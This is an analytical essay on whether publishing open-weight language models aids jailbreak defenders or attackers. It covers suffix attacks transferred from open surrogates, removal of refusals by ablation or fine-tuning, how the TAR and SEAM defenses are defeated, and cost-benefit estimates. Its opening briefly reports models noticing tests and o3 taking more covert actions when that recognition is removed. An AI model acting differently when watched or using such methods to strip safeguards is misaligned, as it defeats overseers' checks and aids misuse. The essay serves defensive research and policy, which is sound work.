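Some jailbreaks may not work on small models. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees raised the problem of abilities that appear only in larger models. One described a task in which the user replaces words with variable names and continues the conversation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little trouble with it, while an open model of 20 billion parameters struggled. A jailbreak that disguises a request in a similar way would fail on a model that can't follow the disguise, so researchers couldn't use that model to test a defense against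 it.

Capable models can also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research reports that o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed this recognition from its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview stated that it recognized a test 0.8% of the time and recognized one without saying so, as shown only by its internals, 6.5% of the time. These tests concerned deception rather than jailbreaks. But if a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, its defense will look stronger than it is, and experiments on a small model that rarely recognizes tests would not reveal the problem.

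According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a model also has more dangerous capabilities without its safeguards than with them, and the gap grows with model size. This makes failures on large models more serious, but it doesn't show that defenses fail on them more often.

These doubts are a good reason to study large models, but they don't establish that the weights must be public. Company staff can already test defenses on the largest systems, and supervised access could let others do the same. Public weights also help fewer defenders as models grow, because serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The framework makes this point about attackers, but it applies equally to university laboratories, as Xhonneux and colleagues found when they wanted to train larger models.

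### What selected access leaves out

Supervised access lets the developer decide who can study the model, a weakness that open weights avoid. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. If a developer can refuse a government institute it has worked with before, a little-known critic has even less assurance of access.

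Schwinn and Geisler broke models defended with circuit breakers within seven weeks, and they credited the release of code and weights with making their test easier. If Zou and colleagues had developed circuit breakers on a company's servers, the company would have had to approve an attempt to discredit one of its own defenses. It might have agreed, but probably not that quickly.

Replication has similar problems. MixAT compared earlier defenses partly by running weights that other teams had released. For such a comparison on a hosted model, the company would have to keep the same version available and give each new team access. Charnock and colleagues therefore list lasting access to a fixed version as one condition for independent replication.

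Meeting part of this objection doesn't require a near-frontier release, because others found the flaws in both cases using open models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger open model would let more people check how the same method works at scale, but they still couldn't check the safeguards on Claude or Gemini, which depend on private models, classifiers and traffic.

Another concern is whether evaluators may reveal what access they have, which was discussed in response to *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026. A METR employee said this would depend on METR's agreement with the developer, but considered it unreasonable for a developer to block publication without good reason. Some participants saw a case for discretion, because other groups might start asking for the same access. Others thought it clearly harmful for evaluators to give up the right to complain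 in public. Another participant said that developers had once granted access to unreleased models informally, but that such access might now need government approval.

Anthropic and Google have both published the designs and weaknesses of their probes, and METR says it had more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. But Anthropic kept Claude's architecture confidential, so outsiders can reproduce the probe only on other models. A company can also publish its successes promptly and withhold its unsuccessful defenses, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

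Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposes that an independent body run the access program and that companies adopt safe harbor policies, which protect researchers who test models in good faith. These measures would address the exclusion of critics more directly than a promise from the developer. Restricted access would still require continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, as Özcan and colleagues note, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* warns that such programs may reinforce existing inequalities among researchers.

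A staged release gives selected outsiders access first and publishes the weights later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the developer's own account. Under such a plan, critics have to wait for the weights but don't need the developer's approval to use them after release.

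## What open weights give attackers

After a release, attackers, like researchers, don't need the developer's approval to use the weights. They can use an open model as a surrogate, developing jailbreaks on it to try on a closed model. They can also remove the open model's safeguards and use the model itself. Either use adds harm only to the extent that attackers couldn't have achieved the same result another way.

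### Jailbreaks developed on a surrogate

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on a closed service has to send every attempt to the company, which can record the attempts, limit them and block the account. With an open-weight model as a surrogate, the attacker can use gradients to guide thousands of private attempts and send the company only the finished jailbreak. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider such transfer attacks the most realistic threat to image classifiers for this reason. Keeping weights secret prevents white-box attacks, and limiting queries hinders trial and error, but an attack that transfers may need only one submission.

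In a July 2023 paper, Andy Zou and three co-authors reported as a central result that attack suffixes optimized on open models could also work on closed ones. They optimized the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on close to 90% of requests to GPT-3.5, about half of those to GPT-4, 66% of those to Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of those to Claude 2. They suggested that the rates on OpenAI's models might be high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which would make it a close imitation of its target.

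In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer again with a newer attack designed to transfer between models. They developed suffixes on three open models and tested them on three closed ones, then repeated the experiment after training a defense, also called TrapSuffix, into each open model.

| Surrogate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 22% | 5% | 4% |
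| Qwen2.5 7B, with the defense | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, with the defense | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| Vicuna 13B, original | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B, with the defense | 2% | 5% | 4% |

Suffixes from Vicuna had worked very well on GPT-3.5 in 2023, but in the later study they succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo only 2% of the time. The two studies used different attacks, requests and judges, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but even the best surrogate in the table had a much lower success rate than those reported for OpenAI's models in 2023.

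All three targets are well behind the closed models of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, in which fixed disguises for harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A transferred suffix is also fixed by the time it reaches its target, so it may do equally badly, but that study did not develop its disguises on surrogate models.

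### A defense trained into the surrogate

TrapSuffix plants traps for the attacker's search. The defender chooses 100 strings that are rare in ordinary text and trains the model so that a search for suffixes drifts toward them. Write J(s) for the attacker's loss with suffix s, which is −log of the probability that the model gives the harmful reply. The attacker is looking for a low J. For a random suffix s and a copy s′ in which a trap string replaces some tokens, two of the training terms are

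L₁ = max(0, J(s′) − J(s) + 0.42)

L₂ = 2.0 − J(s′)

L₁ gives the trap a lower loss than the neighboring suffix, which steers the search toward the trap. L₂ makes the harmful reply unlikely even when the trap is present. Suppose both suffixes start with a loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a 22% chance of the harmful reply. L₁ is then 0.42 and L₂ is 0.5. If training raises the neighboring suffix's loss, J(s), to 3.0 and the trap's loss, J(s′), to 2.5, L₁ falls to 0 and L₂ to −0.5. The search still favors the trap, but the chance of a harmful reply is now 8% with the trap and 5% with the neighboring suffix.

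Another loss term biases the gradients toward the trap strings. A fourth trains the model to give a harmless answer instead of a refusal when its input contains a trap string, because some automated attacks stop as soon as the model stops refusing. As in adversarial training, a utility loss on ordinary requests preserves the model's other behavior.

On Llama 3, the defense reduced average transfer to the closed models from 15% to 10.7%, and to four other open models from 20.8% to 8%. If each rate for the closed models comes from 100 requests, successes on those models fell from 45 in 300 to 32, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The defense did not consistently reduce transfer from the other two surrogates. Suffixes from the defended Qwen succeeded on open models 14.5% of the time, up from 10%, mostly because their success rate on one target, Yi 1.5 9B, doubled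 to 51%.

Du and colleagues' main claim is that attacks on the defended models themselves succeed less than 0.01% of the time on average, but their results show an average of 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. That figure also leaves out successful jailbreaks that contain a trap string, because a defender could trace those. Counting those, 124 of what appear to be 1,500 attempts got a harmful answer, or about 8%, compared with 53% without the defense. The attack designed for transfer accounts for 91 of the 124.

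Du and colleagues also tested the defense against an attacker who knew every trap string and avoided them all. The attack failed on all 25 requests. However, the test covered only one kind of attack on one model, and that attack had succeeded only 28% of the time without the defense.

The method has a basic limitation as a way to reduce transfer, because the attacker chooses the surrogate and can use the original Llama 3 instead of a hardened copy. The defense may be more useful on the target. Suffixes that Du and colleagues developed on the ordinary version of each model never worked on its hardened version. A company that adapts an open model and hosts it privately could therefore use the method to protect it from people who practice on the public original.

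### What attackers could do without a surrogate

Attackers can find jailbreaks by querying closed models directly, either by hand or with an automated text search like that of Nasr and colleagues. An open-weight surrogate saves these attackers queries but doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do before.

Surrogates help attackers most against services that watch their users closely. Suppose, for example, that a direct search takes 50 queries on average to find a jailbreak, while a suffix transferred from a surrogate works 5% of the time, so an attacker has to submit 20 on average. If the company blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker needs two accounts instead of five. If the company blocks nobody, the attacker gains little from the surrogate.

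Such services often have filters too, which may catch optimized suffixes because they look strange. In Du and colleagues' tests, two models that screened incoming requests, GuardReasoner and WildGuard, each reduced the average success rate of the suffix attacks from 53% to less than 0.5%. The attacks did not target these screening models, and the *Claudini* results suggest that an attacker who had copies of them could do better.

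One more open release would probably give attackers little extra help, because they already have Llama 3 8B, the best surrogate in the table on average. An exception could be an open model that shares much of its training with the same company's closed model. If the explanation for Vicuna's success in 2023 is right, that model would be an unusually good surrogate.

Attackers can also use an open model to write attacks on closed models, without relying on attacks that transfer between models. Open models capable of this are already available, so the next release adds little unless it writes much better attacks.

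### Whether hardened models make better surrogates

Two studies of image classifiers raise a problem for researchers who publish defended models. Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 working classifiers, some ordinary and some trained to resist attacks, and used 18 of them as surrogates for nine transfer attacks on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rates.

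| Targets | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate of median robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images), undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet (larger images), undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks transferred better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, except for two of the weakest attacks on ImageNet. More robust defended surrogates were not clearly more useful to attackers than less robust ones. Earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates and so had underestimated transfer to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack using a defended surrogate added 17.2 points of error on defended targets, compared with 4.6 for the strongest attack using an undefended surrogate.

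Fenaux and colleagues then asked whether a defender should reveal that a model is defended. They treated this as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the defender a low one. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the error rates are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

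A defender who says nothing can keep the attacker guessing by using an undefended model with probability p. The attacker's two choices do equally well when

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. A defender who announces a defended model faces the matching surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. Secrecy is therefore worth only 0.34 points. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, disclosure helped the attacker in 11, and never by more than 1.04 points. The availability of defended surrogates cost defenders far more than the announcement did, and publishing hardened weights is what makes such surrogates available.

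In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found a stronger version of the effect. They took 36 classifier designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and used eight of the smaller models as surrogates to attack 16 larger ones. Adversarially trained targets still classified 48.1% of images correctly when the attack came from an ordinary surrogate, but only 13.2% when it came from an adversarially trained one.

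The two studies had different results for ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates were somewhat better than ordinary ones against these targets too (the targets classified 26.6% of images correctly, compared with 32.9%), while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. Awad and colleagues allowed changes to each pixel four times as large as Fenaux and colleagues did on ImageNet, used a single attack, and trained all their hardened models in the same way. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The shared training method could also exaggerate how much hardened models have in common.

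If the pattern held for language models, a published R2D2 or ReFAT model would be a better surrogate for most closed targets than an ordinary model, because developers use adversarial training so widely that they would count as defended.

This may not hold for language models, for several reasons. The image classifiers had learned the same labels, usually from the same pictures, whereas an open and a closed language model have different training data and may split text into different tokens. An image attack makes slight changes to thousands of continuous values and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A jailbreak replaces whole tokens and has to get a particular kind of harmful answer, often from a model behind filters.

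The TrapSuffix results don't settle the question. Hardening made Llama 3 a worse surrogate but made Qwen a better one against open targets. TrapSuffix also differs from ordinary adversarial training, and the targets had not been hardened with it. A direct test would be to develop suffixes on ordinary and hardened copies of one open model, then try both sets on other models hardened in a similar way.

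### What removing the safeguards releases

People who use an open model directly don't need any of this. They can run it without filters or monitoring, and they can change the weights until it stops refusing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much this gives an attacker. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = a × c

where a is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and c is the share of openly harmful requests it answers. The safety gap is the difference between E with the safeguards removed and E with them in place. A more direct test would score answers to real harmful requests against expert answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be dangerous.

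Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, either by fine-tuning or by removing the refusal direction. The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests about biology, and the modified ones answered up to 95%. The changes barely affected accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

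With 95% compliance, those accuracies would give E = 0.52 for the smallest Llama and 0.81 for the largest. With 5% compliance, E would be about 0.03 and 0.04. The gap between high and low compliance grows with model size because the larger model contains more knowledge that the safeguards had been hiding. The formula understates this growth because each WMDP question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest.

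Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction caused almost no loss.

E is only a rough guide to harm. A model might answer harmless test questions correctly but give poor help with a harmful project, and E would then be too high. The safety gap also doesn't show what an attacker gains from a release, because it compares a model with and without its own safeguards, while attack uplift depends on what else the attacker could use.

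### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. A month later, OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but could not build one like it from scratch.

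Retraining brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. On four outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

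The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, no model completed any of the exercises on simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but could expose an attacker working on a live system.

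According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach its High level of capability in either field. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. However, the team did not retrain the other open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. The study also used limited training data and simpler software around the model than a determined attacker might build, and both make gpt-oss look less dangerous.

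For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the closed model. If o3's safeguards stop some attackers, those attackers gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests. Better defenses on closed models therefore increase the uplift attackers get from an equally capable open model.

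Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small but warned against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because small increases can add up over many releases. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

### Open models in 2026

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AISI also likened it to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

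According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Nobody needed to remove its refusals to use it in these fields. A model that answers everything has almost no safety gap by Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, because it has the same dangerous abilities before and after modification. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it never had working safeguards.

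Z.ai trained its successor, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the controls between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

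The team that chose the techniques works for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM. Still, figures in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, suggest that the ability GLM-5.3's safeguards are meant to restrict is substantial. On a test of attacks on browser software, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by modifying its weights, and the modified model could still do most of its ordinary work.

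This comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than the safety gap does. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and had offered it only to selected defenders. Attackers without access to Mythos could now download a model with similar results on one test. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious users can do, but they add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

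Other open models are less capable in this respect. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK government evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. The model did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. How much an open-weight release could help attackers therefore depends on the particular model.

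### Which safeguards survive modification

| Safeguard | What happens when an attacker has the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | The attacker runs the model without them |
| Refusal training | The attacker can remove the refusals and keep the abilities |
| Tamper-resistant training | It hinders some kinds of retraining but fails against other methods |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Missing knowledge stays missing unless someone supplies it |

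Developers can limit a model's harmful abilities by removing text about, say, dangerous pathogens from its pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this makes an open model more resistant to tampering. A short retraining run can make a model willing to use knowledge it already has, but an attacker who wants to add missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it. The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less when the model can search for documents.

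The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. The two then did about equally well on biology tests. But halving a dataset is a weak form of filtering, because a fact that appeared in 100 documents still appears in about 50. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether restoring the missing text would have made gpt-oss more dangerous.

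Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialized knowledge of pathogens with little effect on most users, but finding software vulnerabilities relies on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful.

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make the refusals hard to undo. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such methods, called TAR and SEAM. TAR extends adversarial training from changes in the input to changes in the weights. At each step, it simulates an attacker retraining the model and then minimizes

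E_A [ L(A(θ)) ] + λ L_ret(θ)

where θ stands for the current weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack A. L is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, L_ret preserves ordinary behavior, and λ sets the balance between the two.

SEAM tries to make harmful retraining damage the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A small retraining step of size η that makes harmful answers more likely changes the ordinary loss by approximately

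−η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_h, g_b)

SEAM trains a model so that the cosine between its gradients on harmful and ordinary data is negative. An attacker who retrains the model to be harmful therefore also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. For example, if the learning rate η is 0.1, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3, and the cosine is −0.5, each step of the attacker's training raises the ordinary loss by about 0.3.

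Both defenses are designed for attackers who retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction, controlled the start of the answer, or did both. Neither attack requires retraining, so neither triggers the damage that SEAM sets up. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B after they removed the refusal direction, with the rates for unmodified models in parentheses.

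| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% (13%) | 73% (2%) | 26% (5%) |
| AdvBench | 97% (5%) | 96% (0%) | 62% (4%) |
| HarmBench | 97% (7%) | 93% (1%) | 33% (29%) |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR did better, though its HarmBench result is uncertain because the study elsewhere reports 77% for what should be the same test. The TAR model also answered 29% of plain HarmBench requests, four times the rate of the model with ordinary refusal training. A request counts as broken if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which favors the attacker, but ten variants chosen in advance recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. Dombrowski and colleagues add that, in earlier work, small changes to the retraining settings had also defeated supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards.

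Kuo and colleagues propose a partial repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds removal of the refusal direction to the attacks used in training. ReFAT does something similar for models without tamper resistance. ART can run on top of TAR or SEAM, and it reduced the success rates of removing the direction, controlling the start of the answer, and combining the two by 10% to 20%. That range could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate. Under either reading, a 93% success rate against SEAM would stay above 70%. For TAR on BeaverTails, the rate could fall from 26% to about 6% or only to about 23%.

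Circuit breakers would help only if the developer never released the weights without them, and the same is true of even a much stronger method. The model would also have to be more capable than any open model already available, or attackers could use one of those instead.

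## Weighing defensive benefit against attack uplift

A developer who publishes weights gives the same file to people who build defenses and people who misuse models. Whether the release does more good than harm depends on what each group can do that it couldn't do before. Two published frameworks help organize that comparison, though neither settles it for any particular release.

### Who gains from publication

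In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when such arguments hold.

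Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. People skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it gain the most. Published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but their gain also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

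Disclosing software flaws does well by these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems for large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research makes people less secure in a significant share of cases. They expected AI misuse to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to fix than code.

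This pessimistic view applies only partly to jailbreaks, because the flaw is in the model, and a company that hosts the model can change it for every user at once. The view applies better when people use a downloaded model to commit fraud or attack computers, because banks and software vendors then have to provide the protection.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse. They found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, since open image models were easy to adapt and had already caused harm. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. In judging this risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not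 change the balance dramatically. Attackers can now download GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-building, so the 2024 judgment needs reassessment.

The two frameworks conflict over a common excuse for publishing, that similar work is already public or soon will be. Kapoor and colleagues measure risk against what already exists, so a release that adds little to it carries little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this excuse and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule prevents a real mistake, because ten developers who each cite the other nine as a reason to publish will all publish. But it is too strict about weights that people have already downloaded, which no later decision can recall. For benefits as well as harms, a reasonable compromise is to compare a release with the models already public and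 ignore guesses about what rivals will publish.

### Whether open-source software is a fair comparison

Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and repair. Nvidia's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open-source software showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

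Zingg and colleagues dispute the comparison between software flaws and vulnerabilities in language models. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by changing a few lines. With a language model, fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only hides it better. Retraining from scratch is more certain but too expensive to repeat after every discovery. Even a good repair may not reach users, because people run open models offline, often after modifying them, and no established channel delivers updates.

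Software flaws and jailbreaks also have different victims. A company that runs flawed software usually suffers the attack itself, so it has a reason to install the patch, and each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to develop a weapon harms people who may never have used the model. That attacker has no reason to install a safer version, and honest users who install one don't protect anyone else.

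Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about language model vulnerabilities from open-weight models and applied it to closed ones too. They still judge that openness favors attackers, who can keep using the vulnerable version after the developer has fixed it. They also cite a study that found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, so the security advantage of open software is disputed.

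Their objection is strong for the released model but weaker for closed models that benefit from the research. A company can replace a closed model or its filter on its own servers, and the change takes effect for everyone immediately. Attackers can't go back to the old version unless the company still offers it. The new defense may still fail, since adaptive attackers have broken most of the defenses that outsiders tested. Any accounting therefore needs to count the benefit through closed models separately from the harm through the open model.

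### A simple accounting

Measure everything as a share of the harm that people now do through closed models in a year. The benefit of a release is

d × u × c

where d is the reduction in that harm if closed developers use the resulting defense, u is the chance that they use it, and c is the share of the defense that defenders owe to this release. The cost is

t × q + m

where t is the increase in harm from attackers who practice on the open model as a surrogate, q is the share of that increase they couldn't get another way, and m is the added harm people do with the open model itself. If attackers merely switch from a closed model to the open one and do the same damage, m doesn't rise.

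Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defense would halve the harm and has a 30% chance of adoption, and that the release deserves a tenth of the credit for it. The benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. Suppose also that practice on the surrogate would raise the harm by 5%, but attackers could get four-fifths of that increase without the release. The release is then responsible for the remaining fifth, which is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. It does more good than harm only if m, the rest of the harm it adds, is below 0.005, or half a percent of the harm people now do through closed models.

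A release that closely resembles earlier ones contributes less to research. If c falls to 0.02 while q stays at 0.2, the benefit is 0.003 and the release does net harm even if nobody misuses the open model itself. But such a release also offers attackers less that is new. If q falls in the same proportion as c, to 0.04, the surrogate cost drops to 0.002 and the release is a net gain if m is below 0.001. The net effect changes sign only if the release loses its novelty faster for defenders than for attackers.

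The benefit can't exceed 1, which would mean ending all the harm that people now do through closed models. But m has no such limit, since an open model could enable a kind of attack that closed models never have.

### What is known about each input

Researchers have measured d more than the other inputs, but they have measured attack success rates rather than harm. Circuit breakers cut Llama 3's average attack success rate by about 90% against known attacks, yet an adaptive attack later succeeded on every request. The right value of d depends on how much of the harm comes from people who copy known jailbreaks. If the defense stops 90% of those people and nobody else, d is 0.63 when they cause 70% of the harm and 0.27 when they cause 30%.

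The value of u depends on the defense. Google has documented adapting open research for its probes, but no closed developer has reported using most of the training methods that came from open models, so 0.3 may be generous for those methods. We can't put a number on c from the evidence, but a single release usually deserves little of the credit. Researchers needed some open models, but several of the main defenses also worked on older ones.

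Experiments on transfer provide some evidence about t, but they count successful jailbreaks without measuring the resulting harm. Zingg and colleagues note that black-box attacks already succeed often, which suggests that q is low. No study has measured q directly.

The least certain input is m. Tests show what open models can do and how easily people remove their safeguards. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) adds that powerful open-weight models have played a part in many misuse incidents. But an incident counts toward m only if the attacker couldn't have done the same harm with another tool. The total harm that people do through closed models, which every other figure depends on, is also unknown.

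Because these uncertainties multiply, the benefit could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.12 if the true values of d, u and c could each be half or twice those in the example. If t and q are equally uncertain, the harm from surrogate use could be between 0.0025 and 0.04. With inputs this rough, the formula is too imprecise to settle a close case, but it can show which input a decision depends on.

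### Three kinds of release

The inputs in this table are also invented. The last column shows how small m has to be for the release to do more good than harm.

| Release | d | u | c | t | q | Benefit | Surrogate cost | Gain if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model, similar to earlier ones | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Near-frontier model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
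| Small public model, republished with a new defense | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A small research model probably does a little net good. Attackers who want a capable assistant already have better open models, so m should be close to zero. The benefit is also small unless the model offers something new. Small models can still be harmful in some fields. Kapoor and colleagues note that image generators capable of making abusive images can run on a phone.

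For a near-frontier model, m could plausibly be far above the threshold. GLM-5.3 shows how quickly the risk can change. CAISI judged its predecessor, released in June 2026, significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. In August, according to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of building exploits. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model built a working exploit from two known browser flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

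The research benefit doesn't grow at the same rate, because few university laboratories can afford to retrain a large model and supervised access could support the same experiments. Under these assumptions, better jailbreak defenses alone would rarely justify releasing the most capable model available. Justifying release would require other benefits that this formula leaves out, such as competition, lower costs or the model's use in securing computer networks.

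A model released with a new defense has a larger c, because outsiders can test the defense and find its flaws before companies rely on it. But u and q may rise together, because if closed developers adopt the published defense, the hardened model becomes more useful for practicing attacks on their models. Researchers have found this effect in experiments with image classifiers but haven't established it for language models.

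Developers can limit the attack uplift from releasing a hardened model by adding the defense to a model that is already public. Attackers can already download the unprotected original, so the hardened copy gives them almost no additional help. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest giving a release a defensive bias by putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those more fully than the parts that help attackers.

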